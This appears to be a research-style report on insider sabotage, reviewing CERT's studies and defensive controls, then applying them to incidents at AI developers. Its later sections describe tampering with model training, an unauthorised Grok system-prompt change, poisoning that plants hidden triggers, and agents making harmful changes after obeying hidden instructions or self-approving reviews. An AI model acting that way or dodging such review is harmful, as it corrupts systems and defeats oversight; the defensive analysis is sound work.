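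The case fits MERIT less well in other respects. In the model, the path to an attack takes months and relies on hidden access, but the twins seem to have gone from dismissal to attack in minutes, using an account the company knew about. They had misused their access before, but not out of resentment. On 1 February Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a discrimination complaint through a government website that Opexus hosted. Sohaib found it in plain text in a database, and Muneeb used it to get into that person's email.

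Accounts differ on why Opexus dismissed them. Inquisitr, following the Justice Department, reported that the company had learned of Sohaib's earlier felony conviction. Information Age linked the dismissal to the stolen password. Both may have played a part.

The twins' earlier convictions complicate the argument that arrest records don't help to spot saboteurs. In 2015 both pleaded guilty to crimes that included conspiring to get into a government computer without permission, and Sohaib had used a contract job at the State Department to look up coworkers and the agent investigating him. Very few applicants for an administrator's post have a record like that, so it is a far more specific sign than an arrest. Opexus later admitted that its background checks were not thorough enough. It learned of the convictions when the brothers were already working on government data, and it acted on the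 discovery without closing both accounts, which gave them a reason to attack and the means to do it.

### What has changed since 2002

The twins' dismissal by video call shows the clearest change. A guard escorted Lloyd out of Omega's building, but a company cannot escort a remote employee away from his own desk. It can only close his accounts and connections, and he learns of his dismissal while sitting at a working computer. The software engineer who deleted files through a connection he had left open was an early case of the same weakness.

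Hosting has increased how much one insider can reach. In the earlier period, a technician planted a virus on the systems of five of his employer's customers. The Akhters' employer kept many agencies' data together, so a single account was enough to delete 96 databases.

Stored passwords pose a different risk from the shared passwords in the earlier cases, because Sohaib could get a stranger's password without anyone giving it to him. But the deletions did not involve that password, and Muneeb needed only his own account to carry them out.

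Hiding the evidence now takes less knowledge. *Братья-хакеры удалили 96 государственных баз данных в отместку за увольнение* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site CNews, reports that Muneeb asked an AI system how to clear the logs of a database server and a Windows server. It also reports that the twins planned the attack aloud while still on the call in which they lost their jobs, and that Opexus's system recorded and transcribed what they said. Sims wrote that the court documents did not reveal how the brothers had communicated, so the detail about the call is less certain than the transcript. Either way, deleting the server logs could not remove a record kept elsewhere.

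Extortion may also be changing the pattern. The sole administrator in the IT report wanted two days' wages, but the infrastructure engineer who went to prison in 2026 demanded 20 bitcoin. Cryptocurrency makes it easier to demand larger sums and to do so anonymously. CERT sorts cases by the insider's aim, so it would probably class the engineer's attack as a crime for money and exclude it from its sabotage figures. If such cases become common, those figures will still show revenge as the main motive, even as more of the people who disable their employers' systems do it for money.

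## Which defences do the studies support, and have they been tested?

The studies give good support to a few simple controls on access and backups, because the case files record how an insider got in or why the damage lasted. They give much less support to advice on keeping employees from turning against their employer, which comes mostly from the MERIT model. In 2016 CERT tried to measure whether insiders misbehave less where staff feel better treated, but only 23 organisations gave usable answers.

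Moore and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote to the 2008 MERIT report that the case data do not support the effectiveness of their proposed countermeasures, since "we were rarely able to obtain that kind of data". They based the proposals on their expert opinion and their analysis of the problem. The footnote covers access controls as well as advice on management. The case for access controls is still stronger, because it is clear without a comparison group that changing a password shuts out someone who knows only the old one.

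### Closing the routes that insiders used

Moore and colleagues advise employers to disable all of an employee's access paths before telling him he is dismissed. Keeney and colleagues say this requires closing his accounts, remote access and firewall access, cutting any connection he has left open, cancelling his building pass, and reminding coworkers to change any password he might know. They recommend doing the same for temporary staff and contractors, and auditing accounts immediately before and after anyone leaves.

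Most of these steps address a problem seen in a particular case, such as the software engineer's open connection or the coworker who let the dismissed administrator into the cancer research project's building.

Closing every access route, not only the insider's own account, might have helped in the 28 or so cases where the insider had lost access or the employer had forgotten to disable it. The other 21 insiders still had authorised access, so even a perfect exit procedure would not have stopped them.

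Employers cannot always remove access before the insider knows he is leaving. Eleven of the 29 former staff had resigned, and people who resign choose when to do it. The webmaster at the government facility found his unsent dismissal letter on his supervisor's computer. Removing access also does not stop a logic bomb that is already in place, and in Davis Lu's case it triggered one.

Demotions need the same care. Moore and colleagues found that some organisations had let demoted employees keep the privileges of their old jobs.

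The simplest of the controls is to change shared passwords when an employee leaves. The organisation had not done this in 65% of the 26 cases with data.

The 65% does not show that this lapse makes sabotage more likely, because Keeney and colleagues had no figure for organisations that were not sabotaged. Still, where an insider got in with an old password, changing it would have closed that route. At most about 13 of the 49 insiders used a shared account in the attack. About 15 used another person's own username and password, which would still have worked after the group passwords were changed.

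### A second person's approval

A single administrator can release code across a whole network. Keeney and colleagues recommend requiring a second person's approval for such changes, so that a saboteur would need an accomplice. One company had given administrator access to a programmer, although administration was not his job, and he used it to plant a logic bomb that cut off customers. The administrator who was angry about his bonus spread his logic bomb through the company's standard system for distributing software. A second reviewer might have stopped either of them.

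The rule fails if one person can use another person's account. The programmer who submitted his sabotaged code under his boss's username could probably have approved it himself. The rule also fails if the second person is in on the plan. Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter both had technical jobs at Opexus, and either might have approved the other's request.

A two-person rule is no use where there is only one administrator, and many of the smaller victims probably had nobody to act as the second person. One employer's only administrator withheld its passwords until it paid him. Keeney and colleagues report that he had also created a backdoor account, which he used after handing them over to run a program that captured other people's passwords.

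Appointing a second administrator can cause trouble. In the MERIT model, an administrator who has run a system alone for years may see a new colleague as a loss of control, as Ian did when iAssemble hired Lance. At Omega Engineering, Timothy Lloyd never gave access to the three people his supervisor named. Sharing control is easier at the start, before one person gets used to having sole control.

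### Finding hidden code and recovering from damage

To find logic bombs, Keeney and colleagues recommend a trusted baseline, a record of how each machine should be set up. The organisation stores this record securely and regularly compares each machine with it. Someone then checks whether each unexpected file is a legitimate change or malicious code.

A network administrator's time bomb emptied three servers, then emptied them again after a consultant had restored them. Comparing the servers with a baseline after the first attack would probably have revealed the script that was still on them.

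Keeney and colleagues call comparing a system with a baseline one of the most effective ways to detect malicious code, but they warn that it needs strict monitoring and follow-through. The person who maintains the baseline must not be the one it is meant to check, which again leaves a sole administrator unchecked. The baseline also has to change with every approved release, so any malicious code in a release becomes part of it. The angry administrator's logic bomb might have passed for that reason. A baseline would also have given little warning of most of the 49 attacks, because 30 insiders used only simple methods such as ordinary commands.

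Backups help regardless of who the attacker is or how he gets in. They let the software engineer's former employer resume production within hours, whereas the cancer research project never got its data back. One insider was responsible for backups and deleted critical data that he knew was not backed up. Another got the only backup tape from a human resources manager who was involved in the plan to dismiss him.

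Keeney and colleagues recommend that organisations test their backups and protect them against theft, alteration and destruction. In practice, this means no one person should be able to destroy both the data and every backup.

Backups cannot undo the disclosure of data. The application developer emailed customers their own passwords, and 20% of the cases involved unauthorised disclosure.

The evidence for all these controls has the same weakness. The files show which route an insider took, but not whether he would have given up if that route had been closed. In the case of the administrator whose employer forgot his remote access and the root password, Keeney and colleagues wrote only that fixing these oversights "might" have prevented the attack.

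Employers can check that the controls work by trying a former employee's credentials the day after he leaves, restoring a server from its backup, or planting a harmless file to see whether anyone notices it. These tests would not show how much sabotage the controls prevent, but attacks are too rare for one employer to measure that.

### Managing expectations and offering help

The management advice in the 2008 report is meant to weaken MERIT's feedback loops of rising expectations and deepening resentment. Moore and colleagues suggest giving new employees a written policy on what they may do with the organisation's systems, and enforcing it equally. Regular reviews would keep each person's duties clear. If an employee were still disappointed, his manager would talk to him and reset his expectations.

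Greenberg's study of pay cuts gives some independent support for setting employees' expectations years before a loss, but its result is about explaining the loss well.

The advice also assumes that the employee's expectations need to change. But the database expert reasonably expected human resources to act on her complaint, and her employer needed to change how it handled complaints.

Moore and colleagues also recommend offering employees help, either instead of punishment or alongside it. Their main example is an employee assistance programme, which offers counselling for personal or work problems. CERT's 2006 simulation cannot show that help works, because its results reflect the researchers' assumptions about help. The case files contain little about which insiders had received help, and nothing about colleagues it might have calmed.

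Some misconduct, such as the network manager's spying on his coworkers, needs discipline anyway. Moore and colleagues do not suggest giving up sanctions, but an employer cannot reliably tell beforehand which employees sanctions will make more resentful.

The researchers' advice on demotion has the same problem. They recommend that the employer explain a demoted employee's new duties and any performance improvement plan to him, and tell him that the organisation will monitor and audit his work. They think this can deter an attack. It may, but a manager at a credit service firm planted a logic bomb while he was on a performance improvement plan.

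### Monitoring and trust

Moore and colleagues advise against watching everyone closely, mainly because of the cost. They propose a reasonable level of logging for all staff and closer monitoring of people whose conduct has worried their managers. An organisation should set out the policy in advance and consult its lawyers before it singles anyone out.

MERIT can be used to argue for both more monitoring and less. Checking more often would get managers out of the trust trap, but staff who feel watched may become resentful, which worsens the problem the monitoring is meant to detect. The 2008 model has no numbers, so it cannot show at what point the harm outweighs the benefit.

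Targeted monitoring spares most employees, but it concentrates scrutiny on people who may already feel badly treated, nearly all of whom are harmless. Privacy law also limits it. Gardner and colleagues note that under the European Union's data protection rules, an insider risk programme should collect only as much personal information as it needs. The programme may not be allowed to use information that another department gathered for its own purposes.

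*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* goes further, arguing that there is a limit to what "command-and-control" measures can achieve, because continually strengthening them eventually undermines employees' goodwill. This is plausible, but finding the limit would require comparing similar workplaces with lighter and heavier monitoring.

Some checks avoid much of the conflict because they apply to everyone. If the lead developer's company had required backups of all source code from the beginning, its managers could have asked for his code without seeming to distrust him. The same goes for regular audits in which every account's owner confirms that he uses it.

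### What CERT measured in 2016

*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) came closest to testing the management advice. It defines positive incentives as practices that encourage employees to act in the organisation's interests, such as recognition, flexible work and constructive supervision, and negative incentives as those that force them to, through restrictions, monitoring and punishment. The study focused on perceived organisational support, or how far employees believe their organisation values their work, cares about their wellbeing and treats them fairly.

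The study began with three incidents involving disgruntled insiders. Using public sources, the researchers scored each insider from −2 to +2 on perceived support, engagement with the job and connection with coworkers, at three points in time. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and connection in one. All three measures fell as the incidents developed.

Three cases chosen because they ended badly can show little more than this. The write-up is also inconsistent: it scores the second insider negatively for connection with coworkers, then reports that he kept up fairly good relations with them. It describes the second and third insiders as betraying their country, so their cases seem closer to espionage or leaking than to IT sabotage.

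The researchers then surveyed members of a group for people who run insider threat programmes. They got 25 responses in August 2016, of which 23 were usable, one from each organisation. Respondents estimated how often theft, sabotage and similar misconduct by computer happened in their organisations, because asking employees about their own sabotage would not have worked. They also estimated how well supported and how fairly treated their colleagues felt.

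| | Slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct against perceived support | −1.04 | −2.71 to −0.41 |
| Misconduct against perceived fairness | −0.35 | −0.78 to −0.12 |

A slope of −1.04 means that an organisation scoring one point higher for support on a five-point scale tended to score about one point lower for misconduct. Both intervals exclude zero. Moore and colleagues were somewhat surprised that fairness had the weaker link. But a slope does not measure how closely two things are correlated, and the intervals overlap, so the survey does not establish that support matters more than fairness.

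The bigger problem is that the same person estimated both support and misconduct. Someone who thinks badly of his employer may rate it low for support and high for misconduct, whatever happens there. Misconduct could also reduce support, if a series of thefts led managers to treat everyone with suspicion.

Only about five of the 23 respondents answered every question, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They say they cannot generalise from this sample to other organisations and do not know whether the relationship is causal. The questions covered support, fairness and misconduct but not how closely each employer monitored its staff, so the survey could not test the researchers' warning that too much monitoring and punishment can alienate employees and make the threat worse.

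The study also includes a simulation of an organisation with about 1,000 employees, of whom about 150 are disgruntled. The researchers assumed that 0.2% of disgruntled employees start an attack each year, which gives 0.3 attacks a year, or six in 20 years. When employees in the simulation became dissatisfied half as fast and became satisfied again 50% faster, the number of attacks fell by half.

That fall follows from the model's assumptions. The model produces attacks in proportion to the number of disgruntled employees, so anything that reduces their number reduces attacks. Moore and colleagues chose several of its values because they were plausible and made the totals match published surveys of job satisfaction.

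### The guidance and the cases behind it

Positive incentives soon became part of CERT's advice. The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *A New Best Practice* was about them in October 2018, and they are the 21st of 22 practices in Gardner and colleagues' 2021 edition of the *Common Sense Guide*. The chapter on them includes charts with the same titles as the 2016 study's charts of the three incidents and the survey, so it appears to be based at least partly on that small study.

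The handbook's first edition, in 2005, had 12 practices drawn from the Insider Threat Study's cases. The fourth edition, which the Software Engineering Institute published in 2012, had 19, and the 2021 edition draws on CERT's later and much larger collection of cases.

Judging by their titles, about 12 of the 22 practices match recommendations that Keeney and colleagues made in 2005. These include the practices on passwords and accounts, privileged users, remote access, separation of duties, system changes, backups, dismissal and trouble at work. The newer ones deal with subjects such as cloud services, social media and the theft of data. The older advice is still relevant, since forgotten accounts gave access to Muneeb Akhter in 2025 as well as to former employees in the 1990s.

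However, CERT's collection contains only incidents that happened, so adding more cases does not test the practices. The collection leaves out organisations that avoided an attack by changing their passwords, and those that left them unchanged and escaped by luck.

CERT's claims have not always reflected this. In the handbook's third edition, from ISA, its researchers wrote that the original 12 practices "would have been effective in preventing or detecting" malicious activity in the 150 cases. They wrote this in 2009, a year after the MERIT footnote about the lack of data on effectiveness.

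According to the 2016 study, Executive Order 13587 requires US government organisations and contractors that handle classified information to set up formal insider threat programmes. Gardner and colleagues match their recommended practices to the national minimum standards for such programmes and to general security standards, so an organisation can adopt them as part of complying with rules it already follows.

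Gardner and colleagues have more modest aims than CERT had in 2005, when Keeney and colleagues wrote that "insiders can be stopped", though they called it a complex problem. Gardner and colleagues write that "not all insiders can be stopped", and that no organisation will ever have enough money to prevent every incident. They advise organisations to decide which assets they cannot do without and to make sure that essential work can continue after an attack.

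## How far do the findings describe privileged staff at AI developers?

None of the 49 organisations in the 2005 report was an AI developer, and the study's cases end in 2002, so applying its findings to people who build AI models is an inference. Three incidents since 2024 give some indication of how well the findings apply. An intern at ByteDance interfered with the training of a model, an engineer in Beijing deleted his company's models and training data, and someone at xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok.

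### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. It denied reports of more than $10 million in damage and said its large language models were unaffected (BBC, *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*). In a memo of 5 November, ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July because he was dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*).

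Later that month ByteDance sued the intern, a Peking University graduate student named Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. It was unusual for a company in China to sue an intern, and for so much, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case* (2024). ByteDance had first left the matter to his university, but he kept denying the accusation. People inside the company said that he had blamed other interns and complained to the police about false rumours, according to 申妈的朋友圈 (2026), in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*.

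In October 2026 Tian, who by then had founded an AI company, admitted part of it. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* reports that he told Bloomberg he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. On a podcast he said that this intern had been stopping colleagues' programs, and that the team's leader had done nothing when people complained. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, reports his claim that he intervened about five times in ten days, using a program GPT wrote for him.

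His former teammates then circulated a document accusing him of much worse. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) describes the document, which three members of the affected projects signed with their own names. They write that he disrupted two projects over four months. One was a small research project that used at most 100 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. The other, Goku, was a larger project to build a video generator.

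The failures on Goku were intermittent, so the team could not easily tell whether the hardware, the data, the settings or the code caused them. On 30 July 2024, while investigating another fault, someone happened to find altered software on one machine. According to the document, the login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day the team found more suspicious code in Tian's personal directory. His teammates also say that he had joined their meetings to find the cause of the failures. Sharp, the developer who stole his employer's data in 2020, had likewise worked on the team repairing the damage.

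The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for, and rejected the claim for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026. The finding of breach does not settle whether the interference lasted ten days or four months. Everyone involved also has a stake in the dispute: Tian has investors to reassure, ByteDance has a lawsuit to win, and the teammates lost months of work.

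Both versions start with resentment at work. In ByteDance's version, Tian felt he had been treated unfairly over resources. In his own, managers ignored a justified complaint, much as human resources had ignored the database expert. Tian had been an intern at ByteDance for about three years and said he felt responsible for doing something because he was one of the longer-serving interns. This resembles the sense of ownership that the MERIT researchers gave Ian, their fictional administrator. By Tian's account, the incident also fits the study's definition of sabotage, since he used his access to harm a particular person's work.

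### The Beijing deletion

The second case involved far more visible damage, apparently without any grievance. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026) reported that China's top prosecuting body publicised it in August 2026 as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models.

*AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (星島頭條, 2026) describes a man surnamed Wang who worked as an algorithm engineer in a technology company's AI short-drama department. During a reorganisation in July and August 2024, the department told its staff three times to move their data to new servers, after which they would have no right to use the old ones. Wang confirmed that he had read this. On 3 September he logged in to the old servers with his old username and password. He found none of his own department's data there, so he entered a command with full administrator rights to delete the AI games department's files, and went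 home.

Maintenance staff noticed the deletion 17 hours later and stopped it. By then it had removed 89 terabytes, including training material and models the company had developed to make 3D objects and images. If the deletion ran at a steady pace, it removed about five terabytes an hour, so an alert within the first hour would have saved about 94% of the data.

Wang said he had thought the files were useless. Prosecutors found that he had promised to run an outside engineer's model on the company's computers, and concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for it. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. His appeal failed on 26 June 2026, according to 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026). No insider in the 2005 report received a prison term that long.

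If the prosecutors are right, CERT would not class this as IT sabotage, because Wang wanted storage space and did not care what he destroyed to get it. But his access resembles several cases in CERT's files in which an employer forgot to disable a former employee's account. Wang had not left the company, but his right to use those servers had ended about four weeks before the alleged damage.

### The change to Grok

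Grok's replies depend partly on a system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent to the chatbot with each user's question. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the version that answers people on the social network X. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, according to the statement from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok then repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa with users who had asked about something else.

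xAI called the May change unauthorised, reversed it, and said that someone had got round its code review for prompt changes. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. When Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, xAI did not at first clarify whether the May change was responsible. Anyone who investigates a tampered chatbot has to work out which strange statements the tampering caused, because chatbots also say strange things that nobody planned.

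The motive is unknown. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that xAI did not disclose who made the change. The political content suggests a political aim, but the person may have acted on a superior's wishes or thought that no permission was necessary. xAI called the change unauthorised but published no evidence that would let outsiders check this.

| | ByteDance | Beijing company | xAI |
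|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Resources, or another intern's conduct | None known | Unknown |
| Motive | Disputed | Private work for an outsider, according to prosecutors | Unknown |
| Access | An intern's access to his team's machines | An old login that still worked | Ability to change the prompt without review |
| Method | Programs that stopped or disrupted training | One deletion command | One change to the instructions |
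| Discovery | By chance, during a search for faults | Maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours | Odd replies in public |
| Known penalty | 500,000 yuan, under appeal | 70 months in prison | None announced |

The table leaves out theft. Linwei Ding, for example, a Google engineer, copied more than 500 confidential files on AI infrastructure and used them for his own company, according to HK01's *前Google工程師「盜取AI商業機密」回中國創業被判監 成美國首例*. Even without theft, only one of the three incidents has a known grievance behind it, whereas most of the 49 saboteurs had one. Three incidents are too few for a percentage, but they are a reason not to assume that the next person to damage an AI model will be a disappointed employee.

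### Access, credentials and quarrels

CERT's findings about access should carry over best. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers set in training, and on the code and data that produced them. Researchers need to change training code and data to do their jobs, and the engineers who keep the machines running can often access every team's files. A system prompt is ordinary text, so a change to it takes effect at once, without retraining.

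At an AI developer, "privileged user" covers more people than the system and database administrators CERT's researchers had in mind. Tian was an intern, and Wang worked on short dramas. An employer that restricted only its administrators would have overlooked both, just as one company in the 2005 report overlooked the power of the graphic artist who ran its website.

Shared credentials would be as harmful as they were in the 1990s. ByteDance's team could narrow the suspects to one person because the records showed who had logged in to the machine. If the whole team had used one account, the records would have shown only that someone on the team had logged in. AI research teams that share machines and run one another's code face the same temptation to share logins as the teams in CERT's files.

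Disputes over credit and control should also arise at AI developers, where computing power is a new thing to fight about. ByteDance was moving GPUs to Goku in the spring of 2024, according to Tian's former teammates, and a researcher without enough GPUs may be unable to finish a paper. Tian's own work won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, days after the lawsuit became public. As with the database expert, the organisation had reason to value him.

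A complaint about GPUs is still a poor warning sign, because most AI researchers would probably like more of them. CERT's long list of unmet expectations has the same weakness. The complaint is more useful for showing managers what people are likely to resent. Published rules for sharing computing time, and a leader who enforced them, would have removed the reason Tian gives for acting.

Abrupt departures are harder to handle in one respect, because a training run can last for weeks and closing the account of the person who started it may not stop the run. The employer of the software engineer whose connection stayed open after his dismissal had a similar problem. ByteDance seems to have handled Tian's exit well. He said that once he had been found out, he quickly lost access to everything, even the company's messaging system.

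Wang's case also shows that access should change when a department moves, as well as when a person leaves. The company told people in three messages that they would lose the right to use the old servers, then relied on them to stay away.

### Conditions that have changed

The organisations in the 2005 report were mostly modest in size, and many had weak controls. A large AI developer with its own security staff might reasonably expect to do better.

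ByteDance is one of the world's largest technology companies, yet an intern could interfere with a colleague's experiments. But the company said the damage was confined to a research project in its commercial technology team. If so, its controls may have protected customer products while its researchers relied on trusting one another. The small organizations sabotaged in CERT's cases may then be a fair model for a research group inside a big company, and for the many smaller firms that train models.

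| | The 49 cases, 1996 to 2002 | AI developers, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an insider can damage | Files, databases, websites, production software | All of these, plus weights, training data and system prompts |
| First sign of damage | Usually a failure or something that looked wrong | The same for crude attacks, possibly nothing for subtle ones |
| Recovery | Restore from backup, if one exists | May also require new training |
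| Who writes changes to code | People | People and, at some developers, mostly AI agents |

The most important difference is in how sabotage is detected. A failure alerted many of the 49 organisations, but failures are routine in AI research. Suppose a team has 200 failed or faulty training runs in three months, and a colleague deliberately caused five of them, the number that Tian admits to. Each failure then has a 1 in 40 chance of being sabotage, so a sensible engineer checks the hardware first. ByteDance's team did this, and by its own account lost months.

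Comparison with a trusted baseline can reveal altered software like that on the one machine. Checking every machine this way before a large run would have taken far fewer resources than repeating the run. It would not have helped if Tian had got his changes into the approved version of the code.

Tampering can also leave a model that runs without any failure and is slightly worse. Suppose a model would have answered 70% of test questions correctly, and bad data lowers this to 69%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.4 points, which hides the loss. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two models, each tested on its own set, is roughly:

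questions per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.69 × 0.31) ÷ 0.01²

That comes to about 33,000. Giving both models the same questions would reduce the number, but the developer would still need an untampered model for comparison. It usually has only the model it trained, and its staff may blame a disappointing score on a poor design.

A model can also do well on every ordinary test and misbehave only in rare circumstances. Souly and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. The programmer whose code began to corrupt data months after he had left did something similar. He could do harm only if the fault eventually showed, whereas someone who tampers with a model might prefer that it never did.

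Tian's former teammates also allege that he gave colleagues a publicly available model to try out instead of the one his project was training, and that they discovered this only in a later review. Neither he nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims when 凤凰网科技 published them. Whether or not it is true, the allegation is plausible because people who judge a model by its answers cannot see which model produced them.

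Backups are also less useful when tampering is discovered late. If a company keeps copies for 90 days and the tampering began four months ago, every copy contains it. Correcting the data does not fix a model already trained on it, because training spreads the effect of each document across the weights. The developer may have to retrain from an earlier saved version of the model. The Beijing company spent heavily on staff time and computing power to restore its data and restart its training, even though the sabotage there was a simple deletion.

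All three incidents became known because their effects were noticeable. If someone quietly alters a model and it still works, no case gets recorded, so the selection problem in CERT's files is probably worse at AI developers.

### Objections on principle

Few of the 49 insiders acted out of dissatisfaction with company policies. Staff at an AI developer may object more strongly, because some of them believe their employer's products could do serious harm, and CERT's cases are a poor guide to such people. Principled saboteurs may have good reviews and no quarrel with anyone, and a model release, which affects every employee alike, may prompt them to act. Managers who watched for demotions and dismissals would have no reason to suspect them.

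In most known cases of principled objection at AI companies, by contrast, people say openly what they think. Devin Kim, an engineer who led work on xAI's tools for post-training (the stage at which a developer shapes how a trained model behaves), sued the company in June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he now heads a think tank on AI safety.

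According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, Kim alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly warned executives that releasing Grok without proper safeguards "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. He also alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his safety findings. xAI had not commented when the article appeared.

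Kim's record has much in common with those of CERT's saboteurs. He held a senior technical post, complained repeatedly, clashed with his supervisor and lost his job without warning, but he responded by going to court. An employer that treated his complaints as signs of an insider threat would have been wrong about him and would have discouraged his colleagues from raising concerns.

Open dissenters try to persuade the people with the authority to decide. Whistleblowers take the matter to a regulator, a court or the public, sometimes with documents their employer wants to keep secret. Saboteurs use their access to impose their own decision, usually without telling anyone. An engineer who secretly ruins a model because he thinks it is dangerous is a saboteur, however good his reasons. The Grok change may also be sabotage if the person wanted to spread a political message, though the aim was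 then perhaps to use the product, with harm to the company as a side effect.

Developers might reduce sabotage by staff acting on principle if they gave them a way to object that leads to a real answer. This is a reasonable idea, but nobody has tested whether it prevents sabotage. The database expert had a formal channel, but it did not help her.

### What developers' security standards cover

Most published work on insiders at AI developers concerns theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND that became a common reference point, lists 38 ways an attacker could steal weights and defines five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should stop. Insiders first appear at the third level, alongside organised cybercriminals. The report predates all three incidents described here, and a developer that meets its standard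 for preventing theft may still have done little to stop an employee from altering the weights.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections to a model in May 2025. The security part of this standard aimed to stop most attackers, including ordinary employees, from stealing model weights. Earlier that month Anthropic had amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set the standard, to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers it covered. These were people who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. The policy also excluded state programmes that target the company, for instance by recruiting or compromising its staff.

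The people in the first exclusion resemble the 49 saboteurs more than anyone else at the company does, since most of the 49 had started with privileged access. The exclusion meant that Anthropic did not claim its standard would stop a determined person in that position. The company still had checks on these employees. When it announced the protections, it listed a requirement for two people to authorise access to weights, and stricter control of changes to its systems. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the exclusion reflects its position in 2025.

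Only some of the new controls would help against sabotage. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its secure systems, which makes it hard to copy out a large set of weights unnoticed. That limit would not have stopped Wang, who destroyed 89 terabytes without sending any of it out of the building. A rule that two people must approve access to weights would be more relevant, provided it also applied to changing and deleting them.

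xAI's response dealt directly with tampering. It began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review changes, and promised further checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) also reported the promise. Publication helps people to see the official prompt, but someone who bypasses the review can change the live one and leave the published copy alone. For the measure to work, a program or a person outside the prompt team has to compare the two continually.

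### Code that agents write

In CERT's cases, a person wrote each malicious change and usually typed it in. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and it gives little indication of who decided what the code should do.

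An insider can hide a change more easily when there is more code to check. If people wrote as much as before and agents wrote 80% of the total, there would be five times as much code to check. In practice, people probably write less than they did, and reviewers also have AI tools. But a two-person rule depends on the second person reading the change, which becomes less likely as the number of changes grows.

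Agents also make it less obvious who the two people in a two-person rule are. An engineer could tell one agent to write a change and another to review it, and so in effect approve his own work. By contrast, the programmer who submitted sabotaged code under his boss's username needed access to his boss's computer. To keep the rule effective, a developer has to require approval from a second person who did not direct either agent, at least for changes to training code, data and prompts.

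Investigators would also have to find out whether a person asked for the change an agent made, because an account name in a log may show only whose permissions the agent used. But an engineer who gives an agent written instructions creates a record of his intentions, something few of the saboteurs in CERT's studies left. That record is good evidence only if the developer stores it where the engineer cannot edit it.

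AI tools also reduce the skill an attack requires. Tian, who could program, says he had GPT write the code that stopped his colleague's work. The effect of this change is limited, because most of the 49 insiders used only simple methods.

The data on grievances do not apply to the AI agents themselves. An agent may make a harmful change because it misunderstood its task, because a person told it to, because it followed instructions hidden in something it read, or because of a fault in its training. CERT's figures on dismissals, bonuses and disgruntlement cannot be used to estimate how often any of these happens, even if agents are called "insiders", so researchers have to test agents to find out.

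Account controls apply in either case because they limit what an account can do, whether a person or an agent is using it. An agent using Wang's old login could have deleted the games department's files as easily as he did, and closing the login in August would have stopped either of them.
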